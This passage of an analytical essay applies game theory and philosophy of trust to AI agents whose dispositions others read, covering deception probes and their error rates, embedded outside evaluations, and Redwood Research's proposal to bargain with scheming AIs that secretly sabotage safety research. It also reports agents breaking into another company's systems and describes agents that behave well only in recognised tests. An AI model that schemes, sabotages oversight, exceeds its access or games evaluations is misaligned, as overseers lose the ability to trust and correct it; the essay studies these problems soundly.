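Even a reader that plays no part in training is less useful if the developer can keep testing new agents until one passes. If a reader wrongly accepts 20 per cent of unreliable agents, and Alder tests five unreliable agents whose results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 67 per cent. To interpret a pass, Birch would need to know how many versions Alder had tested.

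### Who is signalling?

Workers in Spence's model choose and pay for their own schooling, but a language model does not choose its architecture or its graders, and its developer pays for the monitoring. Readable reasoning is therefore primarily a signal about the developer. A careful developer can still produce an unreliable model, so Birch has to consider the results of the monitoring as well as who paid for it.

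OpenAI has admitted a decline in Astra's monitorability. A developer has little reason to invent such a decline, so the admission makes OpenAI's other safety claims somewhat easier to believe. But it also gives outsiders less reason to rely on what Astra writes about its own plans.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. OpenAI agreed days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised them the same access as employees.

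Making such a pledge costs honest and dishonest developers about the same. What could separate them is the evaluators' report. Suppose that Alder pays c to let evaluators in, and Birch ships only if they publish a favourable report. Let a be their acceptance rate and f their false acceptance rate. A reliable company expects to gain a from the evaluation, and an unreliable one expects to gain 2f. Only reliable companies let evaluators in when

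2f < c < a.

If a is 0.9 and f is 0.2, any cost between 0.4 and 0.9 deters unreliable companies without deterring reliable ones. But if a company can suppress half of the damaging findings, f rises to 0.6 and an unreliable company's expected gain rises to 1.2. Any cost high enough to deter unreliable companies would then deter reliable ones too.

Whether an embedded evaluation is a signal therefore depends on who controls publication. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that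 evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the first arrangements in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that they receive access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but judged that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could often approve the research teams' members and choose which employees they spoke to.

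Apollo's terms are better than terms that simply let OpenAI redact. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI declines to confirm it, so they know about the silence, as the unravelling argument requires.

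Evaluators that need developers to invite them back may also soften their reports without being told to. METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They stood by their findings, but told Reuters that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in future had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

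### Secrets, bargaining and exploitation

Companies have legitimate reasons to fear leaks. Reuters reports that the two companies worried that evaluators might take proprietary information to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. But an outsider may be unable to judge how risky a model is without the information its company most wants to protect.

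Arms control has had the same problem. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. On-site inspections could help verify a test ban, but inspectors could also spy. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* draws the lesson that each additional assurance may expose valuable information, while protecting that information leaves more doubt.

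Readability can also weaken a bargaining position. Suppose Alder would pay up to 10 for a batch of connectors and Birch would accept as little as 4. If neither knows the other's limit, they might settle near 7. If Birch inspects Alder's agent and also learns Alder's limit, Birch can hold out for almost 10. Alder might therefore refuse inspection even if its agent is perfectly reliable.

A readable agent can be exploited even if it has no secret price. A reader might discover that Alder's agent ships to everybody, or find a phrase that makes it release the goods. An agent that visibly gives in to threats also invites them. A reliable agent therefore has good reason to hide its weaknesses, though it should be open about how it treats reliable partners.

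### Disclosure with conditions

DiGiovanni and Clifton use an example of two countries disputing a territory to show how such weaknesses can prevent unravelling. The first country can offer a division, but it doesn't know whether the second is strong or weak. If the first thinks weakness is likely enough, war breaks out whenever the second is strong. The second country could admit inspectors to prove its strength, but the inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak point.

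Suppose the first country gains 0.1 from a surprise attack on the right place and loses 0.2 from an attack on the wrong one. A blind guess loses 0.05 on average, so the first country won't attack. After an inspection, it would know where to attack and gain 0.1 for certain. The strong country may therefore refuse inspection and fight, and its refusal does not show that it is weak.

Their solution makes disclosure conditional. Each side submits a device, such as a program, that reveals its secrets only if the other side's device will also disclose and keep to an agreed plan. Otherwise, it reveals nothing and switches to a punishment. The strong country could then prove its strength to a rival whose device rules out using the information for an attack. Alder could reveal its limit of 10 to a program committed to splitting the difference, and still pay 7.

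DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any efficient outcome that gives each side at least what it could expect if the others punished it and kept their information private. The simplest device cooperates only with the specified partner devices, much like Tennenholtz's program. The paper also builds a more flexible device from Oesterheld's simulating program. With a small probability ε, this version unconditionally discloses its information as well as cooperating.

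A player can still gain a little by submitting a different program, but at most u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1), where u is the highest payoff in the game. If u is 3, the limit is about 0.32 when ε is 0.05 and 0.06 when ε is 0.01.

Conditional disclosure addresses leaked secrets and lost bargaining power, but it doesn't reduce the resources spent on monitoring or lost to a less efficient design. It is also hard to carry out. Even if attestation proves which program is running, sharing that program may reveal the secrets before Birch has met the conditions. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest storing private information separately from the code that sets the strategy. Alternatively, copies of both agents could inspect each other inside a sealed box that releases only what the devices permit and deletes its contents if a copy tries to send anything else.

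Attested enclaves could provide part of such a box. But if Alder's and Birch's agents are neural networks, their commitments may be hard to find in their weights. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained agents could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated in advance.

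## Whether reading an agent leaves room for trust

Suppose a child wants a new video game and promises not to play it during exam week. The parent agrees, tests the lock and timer on a safe, and locks the console inside with the child. The parent no longer has to trust the child's willpower, but still has to trust the safe. The parent also has to assume that the child won't play at a friend's house, because the locked safe is evidence of a kept promise only if the child has no other way to play.

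Two cryptocurrency failures show that a mechanism and the assumptions around it can fail separately. In 2016, attackers exploited a programming error to take about $50 million from the DAO, an investment fund. In 2022, UST, a digital currency meant to stay worth a dollar, collapsed even though its code ran as written. Its holders had assumed that traders would keep the price steady, and about $45 billion in value disappeared in under a week. A mathematical proof that the code was correct might have prevented the DAO theft, but could not have prevented UST's collapse.

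With attestation, Birch likewise trusts the chip that signs the report instead of Alder's word, and assumes that the certified agent will behave as it did in Birch's tests. Suppose the report is genuine with probability 0.99, and Alder ships with probability 0.6 if it is genuine and never ships if it is false. Alder then ships 59 per cent of the time overall. A flawless chip would raise this only to 60 per cent, while better tests that raised the 0.6 to 0.8 would raise it to 79 per cent, so Birch should spend its effort on the tests.

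### Reliance and trust

In everyday English, the parent trusts the safe. Many philosophers would say that the parent only relies on it, a distinction drawn from Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Immanuel Kant's neighbours told the time by his regular habits. If he had overslept, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. We can rely on someone's habits, fear or greed, but on Baier's account, we trust people when we depend on their goodwill, which gives them a chance to harm us that we don't expect them to take. A customer may rely on a shopkeeper's concern for profit to keep poisoned food off the shelves, and also trust him to want his customers unharmed.

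Trust also leaves the other person some discretion. A parent who sends a child to post a letter trusts him to bring it home if the mailbox is sealed. But this discretion has limits. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple has betrayed the parents' trust, even if she meant well.

Other philosophers kept the distinction between trust and reliance but replaced goodwill as the basis of trust. Onora O'Neill pointed out that a patient may trust a doctor for her professionalism without expecting goodwill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes Katherine Hawley's alternative, that we trust people to keep their commitments. If you always bring too much lunch and I eat the leftovers, I rely on you, but if we have agreed to eat together and you bring nothing, I can feel betrayed.

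Karen Jones holds that a trustworthy person treats the fact that someone is counting on them as a reason to act. The political scientist Russell Hardin held that we trust people if we think their interests include ours, typically because they want the relationship to continue.

Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes a kind of trust that requires no view about the other side's motives. Trusting something in this sense means relying on it while being disposed not to ask whether it will do its job. An experienced climber trusts her rope because she no longer worries about it, while a beginner may rely on the same rope just as much without trusting it.

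### Can anyone trust an AI agent?

One argument against trusting AI agents is that they have no will, and so no goodwill. Jones wrote that "machinery can be relied on, but only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". Her rule doesn't settle whether Alder's purchasing agent counts as machinery or as an agent. She interpreted "will" broadly enough to include firms and government bodies, and Baier also allowed trust in firms and nations. If a firm can have goodwill, then goodwill may not require a single mind with feelings. A sceptic can answer that firms consist of people who have feelings, while nobody has shown that a language model has them.

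In *Trust*, a later set of lectures, Baier (1991) argued that being dependable is not enough to be trustworthy. Her examples were a well-programmed robot and a man who remembers a birthday by having his bank send the same flowers every year. A few lines of code that ship the cable whenever certain conditions hold resemble the bank's standing order. The argument is weaker against a language model that has to decide whether a late delivery is excusable, because the model exercises judgment. It remains uncertain whether the model uses that judgment for Birch's good.

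A further argument concerns responsibility. *How Can We Trust a Robot?* argues that robots should earn trust by following social norms, but expresses doubt that they will ever care about losing their freedom or resources if they break those norms. For now, only their designers, makers or owners care about this. Sanford Goldberg similarly suggested that when a device fails us, our sense of betrayal is really directed at its makers.

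Some philosophers reply that we trust objects all the time. Tallant argues that people really trust a ladder to hold their weight. Coliva's *Hinge trust* (2025) describes a basic kind of trust that comes before justified belief and extends to objects and surroundings as well as people. Nguyen answers Goldberg with the example of an old rope. Whether a climber should trust it depends on its history of use, not on the manufacturer's intentions. He adds that the makers of machine-learning systems often don't understand how those systems work. But Nguyen does not think anyone can morally criticise a rope. He is describing a second kind of trust, so his examples don't refute Baier's account of the first.

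Hawley's account seems to fit the purchasing agents best. Alder made the agreement, so the commitment is Alder's. Birch can trust Alder to keep it and rely on the agent as Alder's way of doing so. This holds even if the agent has no will.

### What a reading does to trust

Reading an agent can replace trusting it where reading removes the vulnerability one accepts by trusting. If a short program controls Alder's warehouse and Birch can verify every line, Birch doesn't need goodwill from anyone at Alder, though it still has to trust the maker of the chip that runs the program.

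When Birch can't verify everything, a reading of the agent may be evidence for trust, but the accounts differ on what the reading has to show. On Baier's account, Birch can rely on a constrained maximizer but not trust it, because it need not care what happens to Birch. Hardin's account gives the same result, because the agent still prefers 3 to 2 and a single deal offers no relationship to continue. The agent that gets a satisfaction worth 1.5 from swapping with like-minded partners comes closer to what Hardin had in mind, because it is better off when the swap succeeds for both sides.

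Jones's account separates conditional cooperators from reciprocal cooperators, which behave the same way in most tests. A reciprocal cooperator exploits unconditional cooperators, so it treats someone's dependence on it as an opportunity. To find out whether Alder's agent responds to being counted on, Birch would have to show it a partner that is easy to exploit. A conditional cooperator would pass this test, but it may be responding to the partner's expected shipment rather than the partner's dependence.

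Inspection can also displace trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who trusts a driver to go straight home from work, then secretly follows the car. The trust seems to dissolve, whereas buying extra insurance would not have harmed it. On Nguyen's account, active questioning shows a lack of trust, but we can question first and trust afterwards. Birch could therefore test Alder's agent for a week and then ship without questioning it further. If Birch instead checked every message until the cable arrived, it would be relying on the agent without trusting it.

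For Birch, losing unquestioning trust mainly means having to devote more attention to checking. Nguyen thinks that people with limited minds have to stop questioning some things so that they can think about others. This is reasonable for climbing ropes, which don't become more dangerous because climbers stop checking them. But in Frank's model, cooperators stop looking for cheats once cheats are rare, and the cheats then multiply. Similarly, if people trust purchasing agents without question, agents that only mimic trustworthy ones can exploit them unless somebody else keeps checking.

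Inspection can also affect the agent being inspected. Baier warned that trust "may not endure inspection of its roots", even if the roots were healthy. She also thought that people who learn that others are relying on their fear tend to look for ways to escape the threat. Birch could test whether a language model reacts like this by running the same mock deals with and without telling the agent about the inspection, and comparing how often it ships.

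Under Baier's moral test for trust, a relationship fails if either side relies on something in the other, such as ignorance or fear, that would weaken if the other knew it was being relied on. Birch's method fails this test if it relies on Alder's agent not recognising mock deals, because an agent that learned of them could behave well only in the mock deals. If Birch relies instead on the agent's disposition to cooperate with cooperators, it can tell the agent so. A constrained maximizer has no reason to change when it learns this, since it does well only because partners recognise its disposition.

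### When an AI has to rely on people

An AI may also have to rely on people whose dispositions it can't read. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, considers an AI that secretly works against its developer but has less than a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future. The developer offers to fund a foundation that will further the AI's interests. In return, the AI reveals that it is misaligned, stops sabotaging safety research and reports security flaws. Both sides could gain, because more capable successors with different goals might threaten them.

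The AI has to do its part first, as Alder would if it shipped the cable before Birch sent anything. Suppose refusing is worth 1 to the AI, while cooperating is worth 2 if people pay and 0 if they don't. If the AI thinks they will pay with probability 0.4, cooperating is worth 0.8 on average, so it refuses. Raising the payment to 3 would make cooperating worth 1.2, enough for the AI to cooperate, if the probability stayed the same. But as Redwood Research notes, implausibly generous offers can look less credible. If the larger offer lowered the probability to 0.3, cooperating would be worth 0.9 and the AI would still refuse.

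People negotiating with an AI know far more about it than it knows about them. They remember what they learn in the negotiation, while the AI by default forgets it. The AI may also know that developers have trained models to believe invented facts, so any offer it receives could be false. Redwood Research suggests giving models technical guarantees that their thoughts will stay private during negotiations. Developers could also agree not to lie in any prompt that contains a special marker only they can produce.

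The proposed foundation would shift trust much as the safe does. Its trustees would represent the AI's interests, so the AI would depend less on the company's good faith and more on the trustees and the courts. Most of the money would stay invested until people could use better tools to check stored records and establish whether the AI had kept its side of the agreement. The arrangement works only if somebody preserves the records and the AI doesn't mind waiting.

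*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* argues that people's credibility is an easier problem than earlier work assumed, and that AIs' own credibility deserves more attention. It recommends considering deals that both sides can complete and verify soon. For example, a retired model could point out where its copies had sabotaged research, which people could check immediately, unlike a promise never to attempt a takeover. The people negotiating may also lack the authority to promise what the AI wants. An outside research group can't bind the model's developer, and nobody alive can fully bind future generations.

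The different accounts of trust suggest different reasons for the AI to believe an offer. Concern for AI welfare would be a form of goodwill, and a legally bound foundation would be a commitment. People's own interests are another reason. Redwood Research argues that people have reason to make real commitments if AIs can tell these from fake ones. The AI doesn't have to decide which of these reasons counts as trust, because any of them can raise the probability that people will pay.

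### Does the choice of word matter?

In a simple swap, Alder's reason for shipping doesn't matter to Birch either. A reliable agent acting for Birch ships if Alder is likely enough to ship, whether the reason is goodwill, a commitment or a few lines of code. Similarly, in the *taxonomy*, the minimum requirement for a deal is that the AI behaves better when people offer it one and responds to whether they follow through.

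The reason matters more when an agreement leaves room for discretion, because it helps predict what an agent will do in cases that nobody tested. Suppose two agents each ship 90 per cent of the time in routine deals. When something unexpected happens, such as a port closing, an agent that follows a fixed habit ships 30 per cent of the time. An agent that responds to being counted on ships 80 per cent of the time. The table shows what Birch earns on average by shipping:

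| Share of deals that are routine | Agent with a fixed habit | Agent that responds to being counted on |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 90% | 1.68 | 1.78 |
| 50% | 1.20 | 1.70 |

If Birch calls both agents trustworthy because they did equally well in routine tests, it may give the first one more discretion than it can handle. Birch should either test unusual cases as well or write an agreement that leaves little to judgment. Baier likewise thought that a person who behaves well only out of fear should get almost no discretion, because they could use it to hide the harm they do.

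## How accurate the reading must be

Earlier sections gave several thresholds: an accuracy of 0.75 for a predictor like Lewis's, a ratio of 2 for Frank's cooperators, and ratios between 2 and 11 for Gauthier's. They differ partly because a misread agent loses more in some setups than in others. If Birch copies whatever it expects Alder to do, an honest Alder that Birch misreads ships its cable and gets nothing, but it keeps its cable if Birch can decline the deal.

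### Putting the games on one scale

Adding the same amount to every payoff, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change which option has the higher expected payoff. This is why earlier sections could use the usual payoffs in place of Gauthier's and Frank's.

Most of the experiments fit too. Manson and colleagues paid three times the usual amounts. Brosig's players earned 40, 24, 8 or −8 "lab dollars", which become 3, 2, 1 and 0 if we add 8 and divide by 16. The exceptions are the second and third studies by Sparks and colleagues, which paid 4, 2.25, 1.50 or 0 Canadian dollars.

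### When Birch copies its prediction

Suppose Birch ships if it predicts that Alder will ship, holds back otherwise, and is right with probability a. Alder does better with an agent that ships when

aR + (1 − a)S > aP + (1 − a)T,

which rearranges to

a > (T − S)/((T − S) + (R − P)).

With the usual payoffs, the threshold for accuracy is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. The payoffs of a million and a thousand dollars in Newcomb's problem give a threshold of 0.5005, as Lewis calculated. The 0.75 threshold applies to the choice Alder's managers make when they pick the agent, before Birch reads it.

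A single accuracy figure is enough only if Birch reads both kinds of agent equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses separate probabilities for what the other side does if you cooperate and if you defect. Here those are the acceptance rate A and the false acceptance rate F. Shipping earns 2A and holding back earns 1 + 2F, so shipping is better only if A − F exceeds one half, which is equivalent to a balanced accuracy above 0.75.

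### When Birch can refuse

Now let Birch decide first whether to deal at all. It ships if it accepts Alder's agent, and otherwise both companies keep what they have. A reliable agent gains R − P whenever Birch accepts it, and an unreliable one gains T − P. Reliability pays when

A/F > (T − P)/(R − P),

which is 2 with the usual payoffs. A lie detector that is right about 70 per cent of people of either kind has a ratio of 2.3, so it passes this test but fails the previous one.

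The threshold is higher if refusing leaves both sides with more than mutual defection would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes *optional* versions of the game, in which a player who opts out gets a payoff O between P and R. The threshold is then (T − O)/(R − O). If another buyer would give each company 1.5 for its goods, the ratio must exceed 3, because an honest deal adds only 0.5 to that while cheating adds 1.5.

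T is larger than R in every prisoner's dilemma, so the required ratio is always above 1. In the experiment in *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, players were more likely to reject partners who intended to cooperate than partners who intended to defect. That puts the ratio below 1, so the players' reading was too inaccurate to make reliability worthwhile under any prisoner's dilemma payoffs.

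Cooperators can sometimes do better than defectors without reading anyone's disposition. John Orbell and Robyn Dawes, whose work the encyclopedia summarises, found that people who planned to cooperate expected others to do the same, and so agreed to play more often. Suppose that 70 per cent of players are cooperators, who agree to 90 per cent of deals, while defectors agree to 30 per cent. If a deal needs both sides' consent and a player who opts out gets 1, cooperators average 1.49 and defectors 1.38. But this advantage depends on defectors being too pessimistic about others to accept most deals, since a defector who agreed to every deal would average 2.26.

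### When Birch should deal

The ratio determines whether Alder should be reliable, but Birch also has to decide whether a favourable reading is good enough to act on. *The Case of Gender* (1994) points out that, when opting out pays more than mutual defection and less than mutual cooperation, it is rational to play if you expect your partner to cooperate and to decline if you expect it to defect. In the swap, if h is the chance that an accepted agent is reliable, an honest Birch expects hR + (1 − h)S from dealing and P from refusing. It should deal when

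h > (P − S)/(R − S),

or one half with the usual payoffs.

This chance depends on the base rate, the share r of agents that are reliable before anyone reads them:

h = rA/(rA + (1 − r)F).

Suppose reliable agents pass 90 per cent of the time (A = 0.9) and unreliable ones pass 10 per cent of the time (F = 0.1). If half of all agents are reliable, the chance h that an agent that passes is reliable is 90 per cent. If only one in twenty is reliable, h falls to 32 per cent, and Birch should refuse even agents that pass.

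As a ratio, this condition with the usual payoffs is A/F > (1 − r)/r. Adding the 2 from the previous condition gives Gauthier's threshold, (r + 1)/r. His constrained maximizers must meet this combined threshold because they both read others and are read themselves. Their advantage from being recognised has to outweigh the cheats' gains and also make up for their own losses to cheats.

Gauthier's p differs slightly from A because one reliable agent may accept another that rejects it. Franssen corrected Gauthier's argument to account for this accidental exploitation. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, each reliable agent receives goods worth 2 with probability A and gives up goods worth 1 with probability A, so it earns 1 + 2A − A = 1 + A on average. The losses from being misread and the gains from misreading others cancel out, so A can replace p in Gauthier's inequality.

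### Converting the measured rates

Sparks and colleagues report an odds ratio, which has to be converted. If we write it as k, the ratio of acceptance to false acceptance is

A/F = k − (k − 1)A.

This ratio always lies between 1 and k, and falls as readers become more lenient. With the combined odds ratio of 2.19 and an acceptance rate of 80 per cent, it is 1.24. If the odds ratio stayed the same for stricter readers, this ratio would exceed 2 only if they rejected at least 84 per cent of cooperators. Even at an acceptance rate of 10 per cent, reliable and unreliable people would both earn about 1.10. When partners copy their predictions, no cutoff is good enough unless the odds ratio is above 9.

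We have to work backwards to estimate how often Manson and colleagues' students guessed correctly about each group. The students cooperated in 66 per cent of decisions, and chance would have given 108.1 correct guesses out of 206, which implies that they guessed "cooperate" about 58 per cent of the time. They got 109 right, so they must have guessed "cooperate" for about 58 per cent of cooperators and 57 per cent of defectors. The same method gives 58 and 48 per cent for people who watched the films without knowing about the game.

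The probe figures below come from the recall and false alarm rates reported earlier. They rest on the optimistic assumption that a probe would do as well on Alder's disposition as it did on staged lies or plots.

| Case | What is read, and by whom | A and F | Gap (must exceed 0.5) | Ratio (must exceed 2) | Who pays for the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danielson's programs | All the code, by the other program | 1 and 0, by design | 1 | No limit | The reading program |
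| Frank's simple model | Signs of emotion, by a possible partner | 1 and 0, assumed | 1 | No limit | The partner who looks |
| o4-mini reading masked code | A program's strategy, by a language model | 0.88 and 0.12, if errors are even | 0.76 | 7.3 | The reader |
| Corrected deception probe | Instructed lies, by someone with the weights | 0.99 and 0.27 | 0.72 | 3.7 | The reader, if the developer gives access |
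| Decision probe | A plan to collude, by someone with the weights | 0.99 and 0.55 | 0.44 | 1.8 | The reader, if the developer gives access |
| "Did you lie?" probe | Trained lies, by someone with the weights | 0.99 and 0.69 | 0.30 | 1.4 | The reader, if the developer gives access |
| People before an announced game | Talk and expressions, by fellow players | 0.80 and 0.65 | 0.15 | 1.2 | Both sides, in 10 to 30 minutes |
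| Viewers unaware of the game | Filmed small talk, by outsiders | 0.58 and 0.48 | 0.10 | 1.2 | The viewers, in 10 minutes |
| People before a surprise game | Small talk, by fellow players | 0.58 and 0.57 | 0.01 | 1.0 | Both sides, in 10 minutes |

Only two of the measured readings meet both conditions. One was of short programs and the other was of lies that researchers had instructed a model to tell, so neither was a reading of a language model's standing disposition.

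The reader's own condition is easier to meet. With a ratio of 1.24, Birch should ship to agents that pass if more than 45 per cent of all agents are reliable. But if two thirds of all agents are reliable, so are 53 per cent of those that fail. Birch should then ship to agents that fail as well, so the reading doesn't affect its decision.

### Where reliability stops paying

These rates come from particular tests, and a reader may do much worse elsewhere. Suppose Birch's reader accepts 90 per cent of reliable agents everywhere. In familiar contexts it accepts 10 per cent of unreliable ones, but in unfamiliar contexts it can't tell the difference and accepts 90 per cent of them as well. If Birch can refuse, the results are:

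| Share of deals in unfamiliar contexts | False acceptance rate | Reliable agent earns | Unreliable agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| 20% | 26% | 1.90 | 1.52 |
| 40% | 42% | 1.90 | 1.84 |
| 60% | 58% | 1.90 | 2.16 |

Reliability stops benefiting Alder once about 44 per cent of deals are unfamiliar, or 38 per cent if Birch does whatever it predicts Alder will do. If Alder can choose the context, it can make every deal unfamiliar.

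Birch may not notice that the threshold has passed. In the last row, companies earn more by installing unreliable agents. But if half of all agents are reliable, 61 per cent of those Birch accepts are reliable, so dealing remains worthwhile for Birch. It has reason to stop only when fewer than 39 per cent of all agents are reliable.

### Higher stakes

A larger gain from cheating and a larger loss from being cheated affect different conditions. The table lists payoffs in the order T, R, P, S:

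| Payoffs | Accuracy of a copied prediction must exceed | A/F must exceed | Chance of reliability after passing must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 4, 2, 1, 0 (cheats gain more) | 0.80 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 3, 2, 1, −1 (victims lose more) | 0.80 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 4, 3, 1, 0 (goods worth more to the other side) | 0.67 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| 4, 2.25, 1.5, 0 (Sparks and colleagues, studies 2 and 3) | 0.84 | 3.3 | 0.67 |

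If cheats gain more, Alder needs a more accurate reader before reliability is the better choice, but Birch's decision about an agent that has passed doesn't change. If victims lose more, Birch needs to be more certain, while Alder's ratio stays the same. The third study by Sparks and colleagues had an odds ratio of 4.00, the highest of their three new studies. At an acceptance rate of 0.8, this gives a ratio of only 1.6, less than half of what the study's payoffs required.

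Making the whole deal ten times larger doesn't change any threshold, but it can make the reading less accurate. The earlier mimic gave up 0.7 for a disguise that worked 80 per cent of the time, and earned 1.9 where honest agents earned 2. If it still gives up only 0.7 in a deal ten times the size, it earns 25.3 and honest agents earn 20. More cheats will then use the disguise, and the false acceptance rate will rise.

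### Reading more than once

A lie detector that is right 70 per cent of the time falls short of the 75 per cent needed. If Birch takes three readings with independent errors and follows the majority, it is right 78 per cent of the time, which is enough. Another rule is to require every reading to be favourable. If four independent human readers each accept 80 per cent of cooperators and 65 per cent of defectors, all four would approve 41 per cent of cooperators and 17 per cent of defectors. This raises the ratio of the two acceptance rates from 1.24 to 2.3, but it also rejects most cooperators.

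Combining readings may not improve accuracy if their errors have a common cause. The corrected deception probe, for example, accepts 99 per cent of honest agents and 27 per cent of liars. If its errors were independent, requiring two favourable readings would raise the ratio of these rates from 3.7 to about 14. But if the 27 per cent tell a kind of lie that the probe can't detect, they pass both times. The second reading then catches no more liars and rejects a few more honest agents, so the ratio falls slightly.

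When Capraro and Halpern extend their model to groups, they assume that each player notices a change of plan independently of the others. If each of ten other players has a 30 per cent chance of noticing, the chance that at least one does is then 97 per cent. If they were all watching for the same sign, that chance could remain close to 30 per cent.

Combining readings with independent errors doesn't help if the readings contain almost no information. Manson and colleagues found that people judging the same decision agreed no more often than chance, so pooling their guesses would have added little. For Birch, a second probe trained on the same examples is probably less useful than a different kind of evidence, such as records of past deals, even if those records are less accurate on their own.

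### When checking no longer pays

Accurate reading makes reliable agents more common, which reduces what each reader gains by checking. In Frank's model, cooperators stop checking because it takes effort to check carefully. A reader that makes mistakes has reason to stop even if checking takes no effort, because it also turns away some honest partners.

Compared with shipping to everyone, a reader gains 1 for each cheat it turns away and loses 1 for each honest partner it rejects. Its average gain is

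(1 − r)(1 − F) − r(1 − A).

With A at 0.9 and F at 0.1, this is 0.9 − r. Reading adds 0.4 per deal when half of all agents are reliable and 0.1 when 80 per cent are. Above 90 per cent, Birch does better by trusting everyone. This limit is only 64 per cent for people who accept 80 per cent of cooperators and 65 per cent of defectors. It is about 99 per cent for the corrected deception probe, because the probe rarely rejects honest agents. A low false alarm rate therefore matters more for keeping readers checking than catching the last few cheats does.

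Once readers stop checking, cheats multiply until checking is profitable again, as they did in Frank's model. A marketplace could prevent this by requiring every company to check its partners. With A at 0.9, F at 0.1 and 95 per cent of agents reliable, each reader would earn 0.05 less per deal than by trusting everyone. Companies would have to accept that loss, plus the cost of reading, to keep cheating unprofitable, and none would choose to do so alone.
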